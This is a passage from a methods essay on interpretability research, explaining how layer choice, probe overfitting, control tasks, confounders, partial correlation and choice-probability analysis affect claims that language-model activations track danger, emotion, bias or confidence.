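Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the model. The Tylenol comparison showed that early layers hardly distinguish a safe dose from a dangerous one, so a flat curve from an early layer would be weak evidence about the model as a whole.

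Hollowell found that the sign of a correlation can depend on the layer. In psychology, arousal means how activated an emotion is, which is high for fury and low for calm. He compared human arousal ratings for 45 emotion words with the second main axis of his emotion directions. The correlation was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. He recomputed the axis at each layer, and in the earlier layers arousal was spread over several axes, so the arousal information itself did not reverse. But a researcher who assumed that the second axis meant arousal would reach opposite conclusions at layers 17 and 26.

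Scores from different layers are also on different scales unless the researcher uses cosines. In Gemma 2 27B, the average length of an activation grows from about 940 at the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31. A dot product can therefore be about 20 times larger at layer 31 even if the angle between the activation and the direction is the same.

Choosing freely among emotions and layers can itself produce a trend. With 171 emotions and 46 layers, there are 7,866 scores. Each has a 1 in 720 chance of rising at every step of a six-level series, so about 11 should do so by chance. Hollowell avoided this problem by fixing layer 31 beforehand, to match the two-thirds depth in the original study.

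The token at which a signal is read affects what it measures. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differs from the mood one would expect in the reply. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure it is nothing to worry about. Emotion scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores at the colon before the reply. Scores at the colon also had a higher correlation with scores in the reply itself, at 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the end of the message. Eight messages is a small sample, but the gap makes sense, because a reading at the end of the message partly reflects how the user seems to feel, while one at the colon mostly reflects the reply to come. Someone who took a reading only at the end of a cheerful message about an overdose could wrongly conclude that the model misses the danger.

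Averaging over the whole message avoids this choice, but it can hide the effect. If only one token in a 20-token message responds to the dose, the average changes by a twentieth of that token's change.

### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

In the method so far, the direction comes from stories and the test uses doses, so the direction hasn't been fitted to the curve. Many researchers instead train a probe on the graded series itself. The probe then has a separate weight for each of several thousand entries, but only a handful of levels to match.

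Here are invented activations for three doses, chosen without any pattern in mind:

| Dose | Activation | Score along (0.6, 1.8, 0.2) | Score along (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| High | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |

One direction gives a perfect rise, and the other gives a fall followed by a partial recovery. Three weights are enough to match any three scores, as long as no activation is a linear combination of the other two. The same holds for 26 levels and 4,096 weights, with far more weights than needed. But the fit fails on a new level. If a still higher dose has the activation (1, 1, 1), the direction that gave 1, 2, 3 gives 2.6 rather than a score above 3.

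A simpler method has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a researcher subtracts the activation for the lowest dose from the activation for the highest and uses the difference as the direction. The score at the highest dose will then always exceed the score at the lowest, by the squared length of that difference. The scores in between can still fall out of order.

This happened on a real model in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of how language models represent numbers. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences and averaged the activations over the sentences. A linear probe then predicted the logarithm of each number from the 4,096 entries of its averaged activations. The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the probe does no better than always guessing the average.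 R² was 1.0 at every layer, which Cacioli recognised made it useless for choosing a layer.

As further evidence for the direction, Cacioli computed the first principal component of the 26 averaged activations at each layer, without using the number labels, and required its correlation with the logarithm of the number to be above 0.80. A correlation that high shows that number size is a large part of how these activations differ. It is weaker support for the probe's own direction, because two directions can put 26 numbers in nearly the same order and still be far apart in 4,096 dimensions. Cacioli accepts that the data do not identify a unique direction, and he did not test alternatives.

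### What the number study found

Cacioli's main result does not depend on the probe. Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is a fixed fraction of their size. If a model represents numbers in a similar way, the activations for 10 and 20 should be about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. Cacioli measured the distance between the activations for each of the 325 pairs of numbers, and compared these distances with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms.

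Differences in logarithms explained more of the variation in distance than plain differences did at all 16 of the later layers in both main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the best layers of the Llama model, they explained 83 to 88 percent, against 14 to 32 percent for plain differences. The number of digits had a separate, smaller effect.

If the same pattern holds for larger numbers, the shape of the Tylenol curve can help distinguish a signal that follows number size from one that follows danger. A number-size signal should rise as much between 1,000 and 2,000 mg as between 4,000 and 8,000 mg, so its curve should be steep at first and then flatten, whereas a danger signal's curve should be shallow at first and then steepen. However, Cacioli's result is about distances between whole activations, and a particular direction could follow a different curve.

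Models with orderly internal representations did not always behave in an orderly way. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". The Llama model was right 75 percent of the time when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5 percent, and 89 percent when it was three times as large, which fits Weber's law. The Mistral model's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. Both models' internal representations also spaced durations and distances logarithmically, yet the models did no better than guessing when asked which of two durations or distances was larger.

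Cacioli treats this last finding as his most informative, but the questions mixed units, which is an obvious weakness. A model might be able to compare durations well but fail to convert "200 days" for comparison with "1 year". He had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

He also pushed activations along the probe's direction to see whether the answers changed. At layer 5 of the Llama model, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, against 0.7 for random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. (The paper gives the layer 23 effect as 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text.) The shift at layer 5 is small, and Cacioli ran this test after his planned one failed because the models already answered its questions almost perfectly. Later layers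 may also use number size in a way that one direction doesn't capture. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the model relies on the layer with the clearest spacing.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for probes that fit too easily. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising which label goes with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does well on both, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the model represents the property being probed.

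The equivalent for a graded series is to shuffle the levels, so that 1,000 mg counts as level 6 and 9,000 mg as level 2, and retrain the same probe. Cacioli's probe would have fitted shuffled numbers as perfectly as the real ones.

The researcher should hold out some of the doses when training the probe, for instance by training on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 9,000 mg and predicting the levels of 4,000 and 8,000 mg. Testing on ten new sentences with the same nine doses is not enough, because a probe that has memorised a level for each dose will pass.

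Control tasks guard against little besides memorising. A probe that responds to the size of the number rather than to danger will still predict the missing doses in their true order and fail on the shuffled ones, so it will look highly selective. Control tasks also don't show that the model uses what the probe finds, although Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) recommend them in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* for separating what a probe can decode from what a model uses.

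### Choosing neurons by their curves

Some researchers look for the signal in a single neuron, one unit of the small network inside a layer. A model has a great many neurons, and the rule for choosing one can determine the result.

Wu and colleagues gave 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, sentences of the form "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with n, the top neurons' responses all rose or fell steadily as n increased. This could be taken as a discovery about how models encode numbers, and one that differs from findings in animals, where neuroscientists have found neurons that respond most to one particular number and less to the numbers on either side.

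The ranking could hardly have found such neurons. A neuron with the response 41n − n² is strongly tuned to number, with its peak between 20 and 21, but its linear correlation with n over the range 1 to 40 is exactly zero. Wu and colleagues therefore also fitted a quadratic curve,

response = a + bn + cn²

and counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic fitted clearly better than a straight line, c was negative and the peak lay inside the range. Every model had such neurons, usually hundreds or thousands of them. They were common among the best-tuned neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families and rare or absent there in Qwen.

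To check whether the bell-shaped neurons were simply detecting particular digits, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's responses to numerals and number words, such as "17" and "seventeen", across the range. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the two response curves correlated at about 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. So these neurons respond partly to the quantity and partly to the way it is written.

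Signals selected for their correlation with the dose will rise with it because of how they were chosen, much like the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues displayed. This selection also exaggerates the strength of the signals. With nine dose levels, a neuron that responds at random has roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of a correlation above 0.95 or below -0.95, so about one in 10,000 such neurons would be expected to pass that threshold.

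Wu and colleagues measured this kind of exaggeration for neurons selective for a single concept, such as Paris. They used d′, the gap between a neuron's average response to the concept and to other text, in standard deviations. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the sentences used to select the neurons and about 2 on new ones. They call this a rough halving, but it is a drop of two-thirds. For several concepts, d′ on new sentences was lower than it was for meaningless made-up concepts. A d′ of 2 is still a clear separation, so many of the neurons were selective, but much less so than they first appeared.

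### Directions that capture what accompanies the concept

Testing on new examples exposes memorising and lucky selection. It does not expose a confounder, because the new examples usually contain it too.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how well a probe can perform when its training includes no positive examples of the concept it is supposed to detect. They worked with ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 as horses, and trained a second probe with those 50 in place of the horse pictures.

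The ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy on new pictures of the real concepts, and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The directions from the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for a sink and a toilet. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that accompany the concept, such as grass around a horse or road under a car.

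That is probably right for many of the objects, but the figures overstate it somewhat. The mistakes were selected with the first probe, so some resemblance between the two directions is built in. Cows mistaken for horses also share more with horses than a grassy background. A probe trained on these cows may pick up legs and long faces, which are part of what a horse looks like.

The original result concerns images, but the method would also work for a dose series. A researcher could collect harmless messages with high "afraid" scores, build a second direction from them, and score the Tylenol series along it. If the new curve looked the same as the first, the first would not be good evidence of a response to danger.

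How well a probe tracks a concept in a language model depends on how strongly that concept correlates with others in the training texts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for sentiment, subject area, tense and voice, and gradually increased how often two of the labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained probes on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes' agreement with the true labels held steady until the correlation between the two labels reached 0.5, and then declined. If half of all texts are positive and half are about science, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75 percent of texts have both properties or neither.

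That is reassuring for ordinary collections of text, where few pairs of properties go together so closely. But in a Tylenol series, number size and danger rise together at every step. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can be expected to separate two concepts that always occur together unless it makes further assumptions. The number templates used to train a danger probe should therefore include some in which a larger number means less danger, such as the litres of water in the desert.

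Sofroniew and colleagues had a related problem with a different probe. To detect a character's lasting emotional state, even while the character talks about something else, they trained a classifier on generated dialogues with 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71 to 83 percent in four of the five kinds of scenario and 39 percent in the fifth, compared with 7 percent for guessing. They then searched a large collection of ordinary documents for the passages with the highest scores. Few of these passages had recognisable emotional content, and even their scores were very low. The researchers suspected that the probe had picked up quirks of the generated dialogues, and they decided not to rely on it. Testing on the held-out dialogues had not detected this problem because they came from the same generator.

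### When the highest-scoring token misleads

Reading the highest-scoring passages is a good habit, but the exact tokens that score highest are a poor guide to what a direction represents. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the highest-scoring token along each of his 171 emotion directions. For 90 directions, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten directions in the joy family had the same top token, a digit in one document.

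Many of the numerals came from a collection of chat logs that replaces people's names with labels like "NAME_1". In a passage about someone being overjoyed, the highest score could fall on the 1. Earlier research found that models gather sentiment at names and punctuation, so the digit may carry emotional information from the words around it, or the high score may be an artifact of the labels. Hollowell's data can't distinguish between these explanations. When the emotion word itself appeared in a high-scoring document, the highest score fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases.

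When Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, 66 percent of their highest scores fell on such contentless tokens, against 51.5 percent for the emotion directions. Extreme scores seem to fall often on these tokens along almost any direction, though less often along the emotion directions than along most others. The passages around the peaks usually expressed the right emotion, and every emotion direction gave clearly higher scores to its own stories than to ordinary text.

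For a graded series, this is a reason to choose the token in advance rather than use the highest score anywhere in the message. The highest score can come from different tokens at different levels. In a dose series, it may well come from the dose itself, where a change of digits could be mistaken for a response to danger.

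## Measuring covariation and testing for a shared cause

Once a researcher has fixed the layer and the token, each message in a graded series gives one score. The model's replies to that message give a measure of behaviour, such as the share of ten sampled replies that urge medical help. The researcher then measures how closely the score and the behaviour move together across the series, and tests whether a confounder could explain the relationship.

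### Slope, rank order and trend

The slope is the average change in the score for each step up in level. For levels x and scores s, with averages x̄ and s̄, the usual least-squares slope is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. If d is the difference between a level's position in the series and the rank of its score, then for n levels without ties

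rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A monotone-trend test gives the probability that chance alone would order the scores at least as well as observed. One version counts the pairs of levels in which the higher level has the higher score. If the scores from the lowest level to the highest are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 and 6, then 13 of the 15 pairs are in the right order. Of the 720 possible orders of six scores, 20 have at least 13 pairs in the right order, so the probability is 1 in 36.

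Here are four invented series with their results:

| Scores at levels 1 to 6 | Slope | Rank correlation | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15 of 15 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 6.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15 of 15 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04, 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 15 of 15 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 13 of 15 |

A steady rise and a single jump at the top level get identical results on all three measures, so telling them apart requires plotting the curve. Only the slope shows that the rise from 1.00 to 1.05 is tiny. But the slope also depends on the score's units, so it helps to divide it by the score's standard deviation over ordinary messages.

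Rank correlation with dose can even be higher for the wrong signal. For example, across nine evenly spaced Tylenol doses from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, a signal that tracks danger perfectly would stay flat up to 4,000 mg, apart from a little noise, and then rise. The noise puts the four lowest doses in random order, so this signal's rank correlation with dose averages about 0.92, while a signal that tracks only the size of the number has a rank correlation of 1. Correlating the signals with danger ratings instead of doses avoids this problem.

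### Why nine doses are not nine observations

The trend test assumes that, without a real link, every order of the scores is equally likely. This is false for nine doses in one template, because the messages differ by a single digit and Cacioli's distances suggest that activations for nearby numbers lie close together. Almost any direction that responds to the numeral will therefore give a fairly smooth curve, up or down. A perfect rise over nine doses has a probability of 1 in 362,880 under random ordering, but random ordering was already an implausible explanation.

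It is more useful to know whether the trend would recur in a new template, but nine doses in one sentence give almost no information about that. Suppose six templates about different dangers give slopes of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 per level, and that each template's nine scores lie exactly on a straight line. The average slope is 0.3. A regression that allows each template its own average but treats the 54 scores as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.43, which looks like a solid finding. Treating the six slopes as the data gives an interval of −0.23 to 0.83. This wider interval is the right one for a claim about danger in general, since two of the six templates have negative slopes. Using 90 doses per template would narrow the first interval but not the second.

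Researchers can get a similar interval by resampling. They draw six templates at random from the six, allowing repeats, keep all the doses of each, and average the slopes. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the averages runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. With so few templates, this method gives a range that is somewhat too narrow. In Hong's 24 trends, the four emotion scores in a template tend to succeed or fail together. Resampling whole templates accounts for this because each draw keeps the four scores together. A mixed model serves much the same purpose by estimating the average slope and the spread of slopes between templates in one step.

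### Adjusting for a confounder

Suppose the messages in a study also differ in how urgently they are worded, and that urgency both raises the "afraid" score and makes the model more likely to recommend an ambulance. If urgency has a correlation of 0.8 with the score and 0.7 with the behaviour, and nothing else links the score to the behaviour, then the score and the behaviour will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which many researchers would consider a good result.

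The usual remedy is the partial correlation, which is the correlation left after removing whatever a straight-line fit to the confounder can predict of each quantity. With S for the signal, B for the behaviour and C for the confounder,

r(SB, adjusted for C) = (r_SB − r_SC r_BC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_BC²))

The numerator is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0, so the adjusted association is zero, as it should be.

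This works only if the researcher has measured urgency itself. A count of the tokens in a prompt is exact, but a program that rates urgency from word lists is not, and VADER got the tone backwards for most of Keeman's emotions. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true value. In Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, there is a version of the formula from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that includes the reliability k:

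(r_SB − k r_SC r_BC) / √((1 − k r_SC²)(1 − k r_BC²))

Here r_SC and r_BC are still the correlations with true urgency. If k is 0.7, the result is

(0.56 − 0.392) / √(0.552 × 0.657) = 0.168 / 0.602 ≈ 0.28

Half of the original correlation remains after the adjustment, and all of that remainder is spurious. The remaining correlation would be about 0.12 at a reliability of 0.9 and about 0.39 at a reliability of 0.5.

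Collecting more data makes this worse. With 30 messages, an adjusted correlation of 0.28 could easily be due to chance, but with 300 it would be highly significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather drives both, and their correlation is 0.49. It falls only to 0.33 after adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, but to −0.02 after adjusting for the recorded temperature. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, a significant false association remained after adjusting for felt heat in 92 percent of runs.

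They also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this to an assumption that the predictor is measured as badly as the confounder. If the predictor's reliability stays fixed, a worse measure of the confounder always leaves more spurious correlation. Probe scores are closer to this case, because a researcher can compute them exactly even when urgency is measured badly.

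Sorjonen and colleagues suggest comparing the adjusted result with the value expected from imperfect measurement alone, rather than with zero. In the urgency example, a regression of behaviour on the signal and measured urgency, with all three standardised, should give the signal a slope of about 0.30 even without a real link, so a slope of 0.35 would be weak evidence of one. The method is sensible, but it requires an estimate of the measurement's reliability. They also derived it for a single confounder and tested it on data simulated under the same assumptions. A score computed from the surface text can stand in for many confounders at once, but it measures each of them imperfectly.

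### Adjusting for something the signal causes

The same three correlations can also arise when the signal causes the behaviour. In this case, the "afraid" score influences how many alarming words the model writes, and a judge who sees those words counts the reply as urging medical help. The score has a correlation of 0.8 with the alarming words, the words have a correlation of 0.7 with the judge's verdict, and the score affects the verdict only through those words. The raw correlation between score and verdict is again 0.56, and adjusting for alarming words again reduces it to zero, this time because the adjustment removes the score's effect on the verdict.

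Zoh and colleagues point out that reversing the arrow between the confounder and the predictor leaves the correlations unchanged. No amount of data on these three quantities can show whether the adjustment corrected an error or introduced one, so the researcher has to know whether the confounder or the predictor came first.

Adjusting for a variable can also create an association. Suppose the signal and the behaviour are unrelated, but both affect the length of the reply, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The partial correlation between them, controlling for length, is (0 − 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ −0.56. Among replies of equal length, those with a high signal tend to be low on the behaviour, because replies high on both would usually be longer.

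The order of events is unusually easy to establish in a language model. Prompt length, template and wording come before the token at which the researcher reads the signal, so they are candidates for adjustment. Reply length and vocabulary come after it, so the researcher should not adjust for them.

### Two quantities that drift

In a long conversation, a model's warnings may become more frequent with each turn while a probe score rises because the context is getting longer. The two will be strongly correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

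In four invented conversations, the signal values and numbers of warnings at turn 1 are (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), which have a correlation of zero. Every value is 4 higher at turn 5 and 8 higher at turn 9 than at turn 1. The correlation within each turn is still zero, but over all twelve points it is 0.91. Subtracting each turn's averages from its values before correlating them removes the drift and gives the correct correlation of zero.

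A graded series has the same structure, with levels instead of turns. Any two things that rise with the dose will correlate. If the researcher has already shown that the score and the warnings both rise with the dose, comparing messages at the same dose adds much more information than correlating the two over all doses, which adds very little.

Comparing within a turn does not remove lasting differences between conversations. An anxious user may raise both the signal and the number of warnings from start to finish. With enough turns, the researcher can also subtract each conversation's average. Another approach comes from neuroscience, where an animal's motivation may change over a session and affect both its brain activity and its choices. Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, explain that such a general change is unlikely to produce consistent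 correlations when the animal has to choose between two opposite answers. The change would have to raise the activity of "up" neurons before "up" choices and of "down" neurons before "down" choices. Similarly, a language model could pick the more dangerous of two messages, and the researcher could compare its choice with the difference between the messages' scores, which would not be affected by anything that raises both scores equally.

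### Choice probability

Neuroscientists have compared brain activity and behaviour within a single stimulus level since the 1990s. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, trained monkeys to watch a cloud of moving dots and indicate with an eye movement which of two opposite directions it was going. The smaller the share of dots that moved together, the harder the task. During the task, the researchers recorded a neuron in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. They chose the two directions so that the neuron fired more for one of them, its preferred direction.

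When the motion was weak, the monkeys' choices and the neuron's firing both varied across trials with the same stimulus. The researchers therefore grouped the trials with one stimulus by the monkey's choice. They then computed the probability that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where it chose the other. They called this AUROC the choice probability. Stimulus strength can't explain a value above 0.5, because it is the same in both groups.

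To combine trials across stimulus levels, they took the firing on each trial, subtracted the average for that stimulus, and divided by the standard deviation for that stimulus. They also shuffled the data 2,000 times to find the range of values that chance would produce. Across 299 neurons, the average choice probability was near 0.55, and neurons fired about 7 percent more on trials when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction.

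Two clouds with the same share of coherent dots still differ in where the dots fall. One may by chance contain slightly more upward motion, which could raise both the neuron's firing and the number of "up" choices. To test for this, Britten and colleagues showed exactly the same dots on every trial in some sessions. The choice probability did not detectably change, so the difference in firing must have come from the animal rather than the dots.

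That still leaves at least three explanations. The neuron may influence the choice, the choice may influence the neuron through feedback, or something else in the brain may influence both. Britten and colleagues favoured the first. Feedback from a decision should build up as the decision forms, but the difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds and then stayed constant.

Later work weakened this conclusion. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, recorded neurons in V2, an earlier visual area, while measuring how random changes in the stimulus affected the monkeys' decisions. If the neurons simply drove the choice, their activity should correlate with it most strongly when the stimulus influences it most. According to a conference abstract about the same work, *Predicting perceptual decisions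 from the activity of individual sensory neurons*, the correlation and the stimulus's influence moved in opposite directions over the course of a trial. Nienborg and Cumming concluded that attention-like feedback from higher areas contributes to the correlation.

Shared noise can also raise the choice probability of a neuron that has no effect on the choice. Suppose neuron A alone determines the choice, and neuron B is high or low together with A on three trials out of four. B will be high on 75 percent of "up" trials and 25 percent of "down" trials, which gives it a choice probability of 0.75. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes three wiring patterns that produce such correlations: shared sensory input, a shared feedback signal, and direct connections between the neurons.

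Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, showed that the correlation can mislead, because silencing the brain area with the stronger correlation barely affected monkeys' sensitivity to motion. They compared MT with LIP, a parietal area where firing ramps up as though the neurons were adding up evidence for a decision. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. When they silenced each area with a drug, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5 percent for MT and 3.7 percent for LIP. The LIP reduction was within the range of chance over 21 sessions, although the drug in LIP did bias the monkeys' eye movements in a different task.

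Other areas may have taken over while LIP was silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none, but they couldn't exclude fast compensation. Macke and Nienborg also cite later findings that parietal cortex plays a causal role under some conditions. The result is therefore better evidence that a strong correlation can be a poor guide to importance than that LIP never contributes to decisions.

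*Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) notes that researchers usually report choice probability as a single number, although it can change with the stimulus level. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023) reports that the direction in MT population activity that best followed the stimulus carried little information about the choice. That information lay mostly along another direction. A probe direction that tracks the dose well may likewise predict nothing about the reply once the dose is fixed.

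### Holding the level fixed in a language model

Sending a language model the same message 100 times can produce different replies, but the score before the reply depends only on the text, so it is the same every time. Every comparison is then a tie, and the choice probability is exactly 0.5 whether or not the signal drives the behaviour, so the text has to vary.

One option is to write 40 differently worded versions of the message about 8,000 mg, read the score at the colon before each reply, and sample one reply to each version. If 25 replies urge medical help and 15 do not, pairing each of the 25 with each of the 15 gives 375 pairs. The choice probability is the share of these pairs in which the reply urging help followed the higher score. After repeating this at other doses, the researcher can standardise the scores within each dose, pool them, and shuffle the replies within each dose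 to estimate the choice probability expected by chance.

This removes the dose, and anything else that depends only on the dose, as a shared cause. The wording can still be one, because some of the 40 messages will be longer or more urgent than others, just as some dot clouds contain more upward motion. Britten and colleagues controlled for this by repeating identical dots, but repeating identical messages to a language model would remove all the variation in the score. The nearest substitute is to use the same 40 wordings at every dose and subtract each wording's average as well as each dose's. The remaining variation reflects how a particular wording changes the effect of a particular dose. This excludes any general effect of urgency but may leave very little variation to work with.

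The researcher can also let the model produce the variation by having it write a short passage of reasoning before it answers. The researcher samples 50 passages from the same prompt and reads the signal at the end of each. Because the prompt is always the same, it can't explain the differences between samples, which start with random draws. But the passage itself can be a new shared cause. For example, a passage that includes "this is an overdose" may both raise the score and lead to a warning. The passage is also the model's own output, so the correlation may partly show behaviour influencing the signal.

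A null result within a level also needs careful interpretation, because comparing within groups removes real variation and leaves the measurement noise. *Familial confounding or measurement error?* (2024) shows this for sibling comparisons. In one simulation, the exposure had a true effect of 0.3, but the estimated effect was zero because siblings had identical true exposures and their measured exposures differed only because of measurement error. Similarly, if 40 wordings hardly change how dangerous a message is, the remaining differences in the score may be mostly irrelevant, and a choice probability of 0.5 would be weak evidence against the signal.

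### The attention heads that were said to measure bias

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how convincing the wrong confounder can look. The attention step in each layer of a transformer consists of several heads, each of which makes its own contribution to the residual stream. Several research groups have tried to find the heads responsible for social bias and switch them off. Alam audited one such method, DiffHeads, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

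Alam gave the models a persona and 60 questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. A response counted as unfair if it chose one of the groups and as fair if it declined or hedged. Alam scored each head on each response by how far the head's output lay along a reference direction computed from that response, and looked for heads that scored highly on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

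Unfair responses choose a group, while fair ones decline to, which takes more words. On the Qwen model, unfair responses averaged 34.5 tokens and fair ones 104.8. To see whether the heads were tracking length, Alam regrouped the same scores by whether the response was long or short, ignoring fairness. The heads that stood out for unfair responses were almost exactly those that stood out for short ones. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the fairness and length results was −0.950 for Qwen and −0.768 for Llama. The correlations were negative because the fairness comparison subtracted fair from unfair, while the length comparison subtracted short from long.

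Further checks were consistent with the length explanation, but they couldn't show whether the heads tracked length or fairness, because they all used responses in which the two were nearly inseparable. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of every response made almost no difference by itself, so the correlation didn't arise from averaging over more tokens. The correlation also persisted among direct answers alone, and with a milder persona. Alam writes that it grew stronger as the persona weakened, which is true of direct answers (from −0.725 to −0.970) but not of both styles together (from −0.950 to −0.828).

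Alam then broke the link between the two. The Qwen model answered the same 60 questions under the original prompts and two new ones, a verbose prompt that asked for a choice followed by a detailed explanation and a terse prompt that asked for one short sentence. Neither mentioned fairness. This produced long unfair responses and short fair ones, both of which had been scarce. Alam kept the ten heads that the method had already selected and correlated their score with length and with the unfair label, separately for each prompt:

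| Prompt | Correlation with "unfair" | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.78 | −0.68 |
| Terse | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Step by step | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Verbose | 0.39 | −0.28 |

Across the 220 responses that could be labelled, the correlation with length was −0.758 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴²). The p-value was calculated as if the responses were independent, but much of the association came from differences between four prompts. Within the prompts, the correlation with length was inconsistent, while the correlation with the label was always positive. Alam had predicted the opposite before running the experiment and reports that the prediction failed.

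The score differed strongly between fair and unfair responses of nearly equal length, which a signal for length alone would not do. This is better evidence than the weak correlation with length that leads Alam to call the terse prompt decisive. Length explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the score there, but terse responses averaged 10 tokens and varied little in length, so a weak correlation was likely in any case. The averages for the prompts also suggest that the score does not track length alone. After accounting for length and label, the score was high for the terse and step-by-step prompts, which gave the shortest and longest responses, and low for the verbose prompt in between.

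Ruling out length as the explanation did not show that the heads measure bias. In 59 of the 60 terse responses, the label matched whether the response named one of the groups. They match partly by definition, because the labelling program calls a response unfair only if it finds a group's name. Short refusals tend to say something like "not determined by gender", which names neither men nor women. Length and the label together explained 55.0 percent of the variation in the score, compared with 53.4 percent for length and group names, so the data don't show whether the score tracks the label or the names.

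Which prompt was used explained 64 percent of the variation across all four prompts, more than length and label did together (52 percent). But the prompts differed in wording, instruction position and response format, and Alam could not tell which of these mattered.

Switching off the selected heads did not support the bias explanation either. The share of unfair responses to 80 new questions went from 0.762 to 0.775 on Qwen and from 0.708 to 0.795 on Llama, and neither change was significant. Another version of the selection on Llama seemed to reduce unfairness by 0.127, but 31 percent of the output was unclassifiable, so Alam attributes the drop to broken text. Switching off random heads from the same layers of Qwen produced shares from 0.641 to 1.000, depending on which heads were drawn.

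To check that the procedure could detect an effect, Alam also switched off the heads selected for fair responses. This turned 8 refusals into unfair answers on Qwen and 13 on Llama, with no changes the other way. The check is more convincing for Llama, because the overall rate on Qwen was well inside the range for random heads.

To test whether the heads' scores track bias or group names, the researcher could instruct the model to name both groups in every answer. A refusal would then read "neither men nor women are more trustworthy", and a biased answer would read "men are more trustworthy than women". If the heads still scored higher on the biased answers, with the prompt and length held constant, the group names could not explain the difference.

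## Signals of confidence

Claims about confidence are easier to check than claims about fear, because a researcher can mark each answer right or wrong. However, researchers use "confidence" for several quantities, which do not always rise and fall together.

### Four quantities with one name

The answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it writes. It is the product of the token probabilities, so an answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.6 has a probability of 0.54. Multiplying gives longer answers lower probabilities, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

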